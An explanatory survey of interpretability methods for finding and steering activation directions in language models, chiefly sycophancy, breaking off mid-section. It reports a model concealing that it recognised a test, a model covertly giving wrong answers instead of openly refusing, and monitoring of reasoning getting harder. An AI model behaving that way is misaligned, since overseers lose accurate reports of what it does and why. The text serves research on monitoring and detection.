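# Mapping Directions in Language Model Activations and Checking Them Against Intended Behaviour

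## What mapping a model's activations is meant to achieve

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing long lists of numbers, called activations, at each step. Researchers who map activations look for patterns that accompany a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), hallucination (stating invented facts) or toxicity (abusive language). They name and test each pattern, then try to combine the patterns into a picture of the model. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and no single organisation or document defines it. Researchers hope it will let developers detect unwanted behaviour in the activations as well as in the text, and compare the patterns inside a model with what the model is supposed to do.

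### Activations, directions and projections

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. The additions come from two components: attention, which mostly moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one position. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the list after layer ℓ as a sum:

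h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the list the token starts with, and each bracket holds what one layer added. The list at one layer and one position is an activation. Because the list is a running sum, a late layer can still use what an early layer added.

Suppose the list held only two numbers, so that every activation was a point on graph paper, and that activations average (4, 5) during flattering answers and (1, 1) during frank ones. The arrow from the frank average to the flattering one is (3, 4). Researchers call an arrow like this a direction. Its length is 5, so the version with length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). The flattering average has a projection on it of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the frank average has a projection of 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9. A new activation at (2, 6) projects to 6.0, so it looks like flattery. One at (5, 0) projects to 3.0, which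 is slightly on the frank side.

Adding the same arrow, (3, 4), to the frank average (1, 1) gives the flattering average (4, 5). Changing an activation this way while the model runs is called steering. Steering can also remove a direction from an activation. Subtracting 6.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 6) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has a projection of zero onto that direction.

Researchers mostly compare two directions by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. The arrows (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, or "orthogonal", and have a cosine of 0, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart, because even randomly chosen arrows are nearly orthogonal in a space of thousands of dimensions, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation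 Hypothesis*. The cosine also depends on how the axes are scaled. Stretching the horizontal axis to double its length changes the cosine of the orthogonal pair to −0.58, although a straight line can still separate exactly the same points. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that studies regularly assume a particular geometry without stating it.

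Yao and colleagues make the related point that the arrow that detects a concept and the arrow that expresses it are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the difference with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text with two units of cat and one of happy then sits at (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the cat arrow gives 2.6, which is too high because "happy" contributes 0.6. Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) instead, which is at right angles to "happy", gives exactly 2.

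Sometimes one direction is not enough to represent a concept. For example, models tend to place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two directions. A subspace is the set of all points that combinations of several directions can reach, such as the plane that two directions span.

### The linear representation hypothesis

This arithmetic would be of little use unless models arranged concepts along directions. The proposal that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues formulate it, adding or subtracting a concept's direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and the projection onto that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a single word. In 2013 researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" gave about the same arrow as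 "man" minus "woman".

The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all concepts lie along directions, so that any activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. The weak version holds that only some concepts lie along directions. The strong version looks false, because researchers have found weekdays arranged in a circle and numbers on a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of the concepts the hypothesis covers.

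Their remedy is to make every claim about a particular model, place in it, concept and set of texts. An early experiment shows how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations with a probe, a simple classifier limited here to straight boundaries. The probe identified pieces correctly 62–75% of the time when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% of the time when they were "mine" and "yours". If the researchers had tried only the colours, they might have concluded that the activations did not represent the board linearly.

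The hypothesis is weaker than people sometimes assume. A concept need not have its own neuron, because no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual axes, so a direction may point anywhere. Concept directions also need not be orthogonal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that they are rarely exactly orthogonal, and that a direction can change from one layer or language to another. Nor must a concept have only one direction. Researchers have found a single direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that this does not make it a unique or complete account of how a model represents refusal. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

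### From representation engineering to a map

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the search for behaviours in activations its name and much of its agenda. Much interpretability work at the time was bottom-up, identifying neurons, tracing the connections between them, and explaining behaviour as a circuit. Zou and colleagues proposed working top-down, starting with patterns across whole populations of neurons. They borrowed the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the wiring between cells and another by overall patterns of activity. They divided the work into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which alters it, and tried both on honesty, emotion, power-seeking, memorisation and several other targets. Raising honesty through control improved a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite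 common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

Others had already found and used such directions, but they applied one method to a long list of safety problems, and the method spread quickly. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Later work automated the search. With persona vectors, the procedure for finding a trait's direction can start from just a written description of the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as a counterpart to training a model's character through examples. The online research overview *Monitoring concepts* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers now look for directions and subspaces that match high-level concepts.

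Large laboratories have shifted their priorities the same way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind described turning from reverse-engineering networks to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Anthropic's interpretability team followed in December 2026 and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

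One aim of mapping activations is to detect behaviour that has not yet appeared in the model's output, or never will. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that translating activations into plain text during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. A developer who had read only the transcripts could have wrongly concluded that the model would behave equally well when it did not think it was being tested.

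Monitoring extends this to a deployed model. A projection takes only one multiplication per number in the list, so an operator can compute it on every token and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The usual alternative is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

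A map could also help people steer a model away from an unwanted trait without retraining it, though steering risks side effects. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, caution that several interventions at once may strengthen or cancel one another. This is one reason to put directions on a common map instead of in separate papers.

The most ambitious aim is to check a model against its specification, the developers' written account of how it should behave. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. With a good enough map, an auditor could check whether the model declines a request for the reason the specification gives or for another reason that happens to produce the same answer in the tests.

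### Two senses of "atlas"

Researchers often call such a map an atlas, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (2026) gives the exact mathematical definition. A manifold is a space that may be curved overall but looks flat close up, like the surface of the Earth. A chart covers one region of the manifold and gives each point there its own set of coordinates, keeping nearby points close together. An atlas is a collection of charts that together cover the whole manifold. Where two charts overlap, a transition map converts the coordinates of one into those of the other. These conversions must be consistent, so that going from chart A to B and then to C gives the same result as going from A to C directly. An atlas may need several charts because a single flat map cannot always show the whole space. A flat map of the entire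 globe, for example, has to tear it somewhere.

Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, comes close to this sense. He sorted activations from the small open model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct into clusters, treated each cluster as a chart with its own coordinates, and estimated the conversions between neighbouring charts. Converting around a loop of charts did not always lead back to the starting coordinates. When it doesn't, no single coordinate system is consistent around the whole loop, and one dictionary of directions for the entire model will be wrong somewhere. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) works at a smaller scale, with a "local behavioral chart" for one behaviour at a time.

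More often, an atlas is a labelled catalogue. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) builds a "functional atlas" by grouping learned features of the activations into parcels and describing each parcel in words. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), the atlas is a picture of a model's 32 layers, with coloured dots for the neurons most sensitive to a chosen direction. Such a catalogue can be very useful, but unlike an atlas in the mathematical sense, it may leave large parts of the space uncovered and need not contain any rule for getting from one entry to the next.

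### Readable, used, intended

A researcher who reports having found "the sycophancy direction" could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that projections onto the direction distinguish sycophantic answers from frank ones. A stronger claim is that the model uses the direction in producing its answers. The strongest is that the structure is the one the developers intended.

Lee and colleagues define the two weaker conditions precisely. A property is readable at some place in a model if a linear function of the activations there predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance over a stated collection of texts. The model uses the property if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. Neither condition covers what people wanted the model to do. Checking that requires comparison with a standard from outside the network, and this comparison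 is the hard part of verification.

A probe can recover a property from a model's activations even if the model does not use that property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested how well probes could recover linguistic properties, such as verb tense, from different models. The probes recovered a property about as well from models trained on tasks where it could not help as from the other models.

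In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a finer-grained version of this gap in a probe for truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and broke its activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Then they ranked the features twice, by how closely each one lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The two top-16 lists shared two features, and the top-200 lists shared 22. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both counts flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, against 1% for random features. The probe's direction as a whole does affect behaviour in this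 setting, but most of the features it weights heavily have little effect on the answer.

A model may also use a feature in a way its developer did not intend. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got every one right. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the drop to a single feature associated with refusal. Together with features that detect harm, it turned the model's attention away from the correct option, and suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93%. They describe this work as preliminary, but the intervention is good evidence that the model uses the feature. A developer who wants dangerous requests refused presumably wants the model to decline openly, but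 here it gave wrong answers as if they were right. Labelling the feature "refusal" on a map would be fair, but the label wouldn't show that the feature has this effect.

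## How a direction for one behaviour is found

To find a direction for a behaviour, researchers usually start with two sets of responses, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They record the model's activations on both sets and compute the direction from one set of activations to the other. The computation is simple, but choosing the responses is harder because the direction captures every consistent difference between the sets, including those unrelated to the behaviour.

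### The persona-vector procedure

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied a procedure for finding these vectors to 53 traits. They credit the procedure to a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, which extended contrastive activation addition. That earlier method subtracts the average activations on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set.

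The procedure starts with a written description of the trait. Zeng and colleagues describe a sycophantic model as one that defers to the user regardless of the evidence, and a model at the low end of the trait as one that keeps to accurate positions and disagrees respectfully. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) summarises the original version of the procedure, in which a frontier model turns the description into five pairs of opposing instructions, forty questions and a rubric for scoring answers. For sycophancy, one instruction might tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and its opposite might tell it to report what the evidence supports. The questions are meant to bring out the trait without naming it. For example, one of Zeng and colleagues' questions invites the model to agree that social media has made society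 shallower.

The model then answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. The original version uses half the questions for this and saves the rest for testing. It samples ten responses for each combination of instruction and question, which makes 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 responses for each kind of instruction.

Models do not always follow instructions, so a second language model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) kept only the responses to positive instructions that scored above 50 and the responses to negative instructions that scored below 50. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also discarded incoherent text. They consider filtering necessary for a meaningful direction, especially with models early in training, which often fail to produce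 the trait.

The direction at layer ℓ is the difference between the averages of the two remaining sets:

v_ℓ = (1/|D⁺|) Σ_{x in D⁺} h_ℓ(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ_{x in D⁻} h_ℓ(x)

D⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, D⁻ is the set of those that don't, and |D⁺| and |D⁻| are their sizes. h_ℓ(x) is the activation averaged over the tokens of response x, excluding the instruction and the question. Each response is averaged first, so long and short responses count equally. Anything equally common in both sets cancels in the subtraction.

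This gives a different vector for every layer. To choose among them, researchers usually steer at several layers and compare the results. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) chose the layer with the highest trait score among those where coherence stayed at 50 or above. Zeng and colleagues most often got the largest effect at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so a layer chosen for one model may not suit another. The best layer for detection can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) detected high-stakes situations best at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but steered best at layers 6–10.

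Steering replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where the coefficient α sets the strength. Zeng and colleagues gave the model ordinary questions with no instruction about the trait, raised α from 0 to 2.5 and had the judge score the answers. If the score rises with α, that is evidence that the direction affects the behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tried random vectors of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction can change how a model writes.

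Coefficients from different papers are rarely comparable. If v keeps its original length, a coefficient of 1 moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead express the push as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. *Representational Control* measures it in standard deviations of the model's activations along the direction, because the raw lengths of its vectors differed more than a hundredfold between layers.

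To remove a direction instead of adding it, Zou and colleagues project it out:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Here h·v is the dot product and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Adding changes every activation by the same amount, whereas projecting out subtracts only as much of v as each activation contains. The projection is then zero, which may not be normal for answers without the trait. In the earlier flattery example, frank answers had an average projection of 1.4, so projecting out would move even a typical frank answer from about 1.4 to zero.

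### Other ways to compute the direction

The difference in means does not account for how widely activations scatter around each average, which affects how well the two classes can be told apart. Suppose the difference in means is (2, 1), and activations within each class have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The gap between the class averages is larger along the first axis, but activations also scatter much more along it.

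The Fisher direction takes the noise into account:

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference in means. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, a table of how much the activations inside a class vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. If the axes in the example vary independently, Σ_W is diag(4, 1), and multiplying Δμ by the inverse of Σ_W divides each component by the variance along that axis. This gives (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1). The cosine between this vector and Δμ = (2, 1) is 2 / (√5 × √1.25) = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.

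A common measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. If both classes in the example follow normal distributions, the difference in means has an AUROC of 0.80 and the Fisher direction has 0.84, which is the highest any detector could reach.

A logistic probe computes 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) for each example. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the result is near 1 for positive examples and near 0 for negative ones, and the weights w are the direction. Unlike the difference in means, they depend on every training example and not just on the two averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out. The two methods often give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing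 Coherence* (2026) found average cosines of 0.99 and 0.98 between the two directions for compassion in a Llama and a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

With normal distributions and a shared covariance, unlimited data would give the logistic probe and the Fisher method the same direction. Real studies have too few examples. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and when there are fewer examples than dimensions Σ_W has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore add a positive number λ to every variance before inverting:

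w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

I is the identity matrix, and ∝ means that only the direction matters. As λ grows, the result turns towards the difference in means. In the example, setting λ to 2.5, the average of the two variances, gives about (0.31, 0.29), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the difference in means.

Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the differences between paired activations and typically needed only 5 to 128 stimuli. The method finds the direction without labels, but a researcher still has to work out which end corresponds to the behaviour. The direction of largest variation may also have little to do with the behaviour, as *Rewriting or Reweighting?* also notes. In the example, applying the method to all the activations without pairing, with equal numbers in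 each class, gives a direction of roughly (0.99, 0.13). This is close to the noisy first axis, and the AUROC falls to 0.77. Pairing helps because subtraction removes whatever the two members of a pair have in common.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* trains a logistic classifier on individual MLP neurons. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of neurons. The researchers can then intervene on those neurons, and they need fewer examples to study the smaller space. But when several neurons carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so a neuron missing from the list may still be relevant.

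### Why the best detector may steer badly

The earlier example of "cat" and "happy" shows how a perfect detector can be a poor steering vector. The detector was (1, −0.75). Adding it to an activation adds 1.56 units of cat, (1, 0), and removes 0.94 units of happy, (0.6, 0.8), so the text would become less happy as well as more about cats. The −0.75 that makes the detector ignore "happy" causes this side effect.

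Sadeghi and Becker explain the general case with a distinction from brain imaging between filters and patterns. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from noisy measurements, and a pattern is the direction in which the signal appears. Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the activations gives its pattern. For the Fisher direction above, Σ_W w = (4 × 0.5, 1 × 1) = (2, 1), which is the difference in means. Using the covariance of both classes together changes only the length. A detector should give less weight to the noisy first axis, but the average activation shifts by 2 along that axis when the behaviour appears, and steering has to reproduce that shift. If only movement along the difference in means affects the behaviour, a push along the Fisher direction has 0.8 times the effect of an equally long push along the difference in means.

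The behaviour may not depend on the difference in means alone, so this needs testing. Sadeghi and Becker tried the whole range of λ in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could do better merely by changing the model more. Detection was best when λ was near the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means in all six combinations of model and concept.

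For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two had 27–56% more effect than the difference in means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers matched the texts they used for detection and steering.

Bajwa and Poesio found the usual split for deception and for high-stakes situations: a logistic probe detected best on unfamiliar data, and the difference in means steered best. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, possibly because the sycophantic and candid replies followed one template and differed mainly at the end, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference in means. The logistic probe that steered best learned which tokens to weight, so it could concentrate on the final answer. The best detector was a difference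 in means taken at the last token, but Bajwa and Poesio did not try steering with it. They ranked steering by how far it shifted the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript showed the behaviour. In most of their tests, steering hardly changed the text that the model itself wrote.

The reversal is therefore weak evidence against the general pattern. A researcher who wants both a monitor and a steering vector should probably compute a separate direction for each. Either way, they should test a probe's direction before steering with it.

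### What the examples can smuggle in

A better formula for computing a direction can't correct for prompts that differ in something other than the intended behaviour. *Representational Control* tested risk-taking in four open models, partly with a game in which the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, with more cards meaning more risk. Some of its directions came from contrasting instructions such as "Take maximum risks" and "Be extremely cautious". When the researchers removed a component that reflected surface wording, these directions lost almost all their effect on the model's choices. The instructions had also mentioned flipping many cards or very few, and control directions for quantity wording alone moved the choices more than the risk instructions did. The supposed risk directions seem to have largely represented large quantities.

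Persona vectors avoid part of this problem by averaging over response tokens only, but attention can carry information from the instruction into the response. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data for deception, the two classes had identical response tokens and differed only in whether the system prompt (the instructions before the conversation) called the assistant honest or deceptive. Their probes could therefore have learned to detect the instruction to deceive instead of deception. The highest AUROC for any probe was 0.992 on a test set that also paired identical answers with different system prompts, but 0.706 on one where the answers themselves were honest or deceptive.

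One safeguard is to test with new wording. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) used five pairs of instructions to build its contrasts, then tested them with five differently worded pairs and new questions. Whether steering works at all may depend less on exact phrasing than one might fear. *PERSONA* (2026) reports only incremental gains from having larger models write the instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained working directions for "evil" from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, although the formats emphasised different facets of the trait.

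Topic is another common confound. A formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email summarising quarterly performance with a text to a friend about how the quarter went, so the two also differ in medium and audience. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists syntax, shared vocabulary and answer format as other possible artefacts. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 sentence pairs per trait, written to match in length, topic and syntax, to try to prevent such artefacts.

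The persona-vector procedure controls for topic by asking the same questions on both sides, but filtering can undo this. If the judge rejects most of the positive answers to questions about politics, the negative set will contain more politics than the positive one. Topic is especially hard to control for with occupations, since a lawyer's answers are naturally full of law. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) gave every role the same questions, including questions from the other roles' fields. For each question, they subtracted the model's activation without a role from its activation with one. They then gave equal weight to questions inside and outside the role's own field.

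The resulting vectors were stable across repeated runs and distinguished even similar roles, such as a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law. Adding them increased the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered successfully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points. The largest gain in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 7.0 points, although its vectors had passed the same checks. A direction built from careful examples can therefore be stable and specific but still have little influence on what the model does.

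Length is harder to deal with. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that models given a persona systematically write longer responses. Averaging activations within each response keeps long responses from counting more, but the average still includes activations from later in the text, where the model may be doing something different. The researchers rechecked their behavioural results using only pairs of responses whose lengths were within about 20% of each other, and the role-related gains changed little. The same check would suit persona vectors, though it can remove too much when extra length is part of the behaviour, as with talkativeness.

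The judge's biases can enter twice, when it selects the examples and when it scores the steered answers. If it rated polite answers as sycophantic, the direction would include politeness, and steering would appear to work because the answers became more polite. Zeng and colleagues compared their judge, gpt-oss-20b, with GPT-4.1-mini on three traits and found similar trends. But gpt-oss-20b was also one of the two models they studied, so it graded its own answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings, which is more convincing.

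Finally, a model may refuse to produce positive examples. gpt-oss-20b refused when the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left Zeng and colleagues with an empty D⁺ and no way to compute a direction. They instead took a vector from a less restrained fine-tuned version of the model. Adding it to the original model raised the "evil" score to as much as 62 out of 100, so a model can have such a direction even when the standard procedure fails to find it. Partial refusal is harder to notice. If a model produces only mild examples of a trait and refuses the rest, the filter keeps the mild ones, and the direction may miss the severe behaviour that a developer most wants to detect.

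## What has been found for sycophancy, hallucination and toxicity

Sycophancy, hallucination and toxicity describe how a model's output looks to people, and a model need not have one internal structure for each. A difference in means gives a direction for any two sets of examples, even if one set mixes several unrelated behaviours. To test whether one direction is enough for a behaviour, researchers divide the behaviour into kinds, compute a direction for each, and check whether the direction for one kind also detects or changes the others. They have done this in some detail for sycophancy. For hallucination and toxicity, much of the difficulty is in working out what the examples represent.

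### Agreement, praise, facts and opinions

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed a difference in means for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. A model shows sycophantic agreement when it agrees with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement when the user's claim is 6. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the answer is right. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user offered no opinion, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy. The researchers themselves inserted the praise into the responses.

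In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical in layers 2–10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose moderately again from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. The early layers seem to represent only that the answer matches the user's claim, and the difference between the two kinds of agreement appears later.

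However, sycophantic agreement in these examples always meant stating something false, so a general direction for falsehood might separate the two kinds equally well. Steering gives some evidence against this, because adding a falsehood direction should also make the model reject correct claims. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged only 1.0 point.

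The separation was less clean elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed one of the agreement behaviours by 7.9. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false assumption. The direction for sycophantic agreement made Qwen give in 0.26 turns earlier, while the one for genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But the two directions had similar effects on how many times it switched position, increasing the number by 0.14 and 0.10. Even with this overlap, a developer who suppresses a single "sycophancy" direction risks leaving the flattery in place, or making the model less willing to agree with users who are right.

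There may be more than one kind of sycophantic agreement. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the assistant first corrects a false claim or stays neutral about an opinion, and the user then objects. The model under study writes the next reply, and GPT-5 labels it as sycophantic, not sycophantic or neither. A human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample.

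A probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma-3-12B-IT, compared with 0.91 and 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The steering vectors for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Facts and opinions therefore seem to share a direction in Gemma but not in Llama. However, each model wrote its own replies, so differences between the training examples may explain part of the contrast.

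A probe trained on both kinds of sycophancy reached an AUROC of 0.92 on each in Llama, even though the two steering vectors were nearly orthogonal. A probe can add two directions and give a high score to an activation that lies along either, so a high AUROC for "sycophancy" is no evidence that a model has a single direction for it.

Steering worked somewhat better with separate vectors than with one combined vector. Baez and colleagues looked for the lowest rate of sycophancy they could reach in Llama before too many replies fell into the "neither" category. The combined vector reduced sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions, while two separately adjusted vectors reduced it to 9% and 7%. Searching over two strengths gives more chances of finding a good setting than searching over one, so the small gain on facts means little, but the halving on opinions is more convincing.

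### One shared axis and several modes

Sycophancy can also be divided by motive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed that it is a mixture of ordinary personality traits. They computed directions for sycophancy and for the six traits of HEXACO, a standard personality questionnaire. Sycophancy aligned most closely with extraversion, and hardly at all with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also aligned with honesty-humility, although a low score on that trait is supposed to indicate a tendency to flatter. The results were preliminary and consisted only of cosines between directions. The researchers had not yet tested whether adding trait directions together made the model sycophantic, but planned to.

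In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) later wrote the trait mixtures into system prompts instead. One persona agrees out of warmth, another to win approval, and a third to avoid conflict. They put Gemma-2-9B-it in 948 situations involving social pressure, once with each persona and once with a neutral one. For each situation, they subtracted the neutral activation from each persona's. They then used principal component analysis to summarise each persona's differences as a 50-dimensional subspace.

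They compared these subspaces by their principal angles, which extend the angle between two directions to whole subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions at right angles to the ones already used, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. If the columns of the matrices U_A and U_B are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of U_AᵀU_B, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes.

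Suppose warm agreement occupies the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and approval-seeking agreement the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

U_AᵀU_B = [1, 0; 0, 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles are 0 and about 53 degrees. The planes share one axis exactly and differ in the other.

Now suppose the activations for neutral answers average (0, 0, 0), those for warm answers (3, 1, 0) and those for approval-seeking answers (3, 0.6, 0.8). Both sycophantic averages project to 3 on the shared axis, so that axis separates both kinds from neutral answers but not from each other. The difference between the two kinds, (0, 0.4, −0.8), is perpendicular to the shared axis. Subtracting the neutral mean from the mean of an equal mix of both kinds gives the steering vector (3, 0.8, 0.4). This vector has a cosine of 0.96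 with the shared axis and zero with the direction that separates the kinds, so adding it to a neutral activation moves the activation equally far towards both. A single steering vector can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic in general, even if the model represents several kinds of sycophancy.

In Gemma, Jain and colleagues found such an axis at layer 18. The leading dimensions of all three subspaces were almost parallel and accounted for about 40% of the variation. The warm and conflict-avoiding subspaces overlapped most, with 17 of 50 principal angles having a cosine above 0.9, and the approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding subspaces overlapped least, with 8. Random subspaces of this size would rarely have a cosine above about 0.24, so the overlap is not chance. However, some of it may arise because all three sets of differences subtract the same neutral activations, so anything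 peculiar to a neutral activation appears in all three.

A probe identified the persona with perfect accuracy from layer 14 onwards, whereas a language-model judge given only the responses identified the conflict-avoiding persona 18.7% of the time. However, each persona had its own fixed system prompt, and the probe could simply have detected that prompt. When the researchers removed the personas and used only the situations to create pressure, probes still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy. But those situations also differ in wording, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in the text may explain the separation.

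Jain and colleagues added eight directions for the approval-seeking mode to a neutral run, which reproduced 98% of that persona's effect on average. The averages for warmth (86%) and conflict avoidance (40%) are hard to interpret because results varied so much between situations. Deleting 32 of a mode's directions while its persona was active accounted for less than 7% of a layer's effect on the next token. The model apparently carries the same information elsewhere, so a direction can be enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. They had not yet tested whether steering can turn one mode into another, which would be the clearest evidence that the modes are separate.

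### Where sycophancy can be changed

A layer's attention component consists of several heads that work in parallel. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering works best in these heads, the MLPs or the residual stream. The examples were TruthfulQA questions that a model answered correctly at first but wrongly after the user politely expressed doubt.

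A probe on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B told these reversals apart from answers that stayed correct with 99.6% accuracy. The researchers then steered with the weights of probes trained at different places and measured accuracy after the user's challenge:

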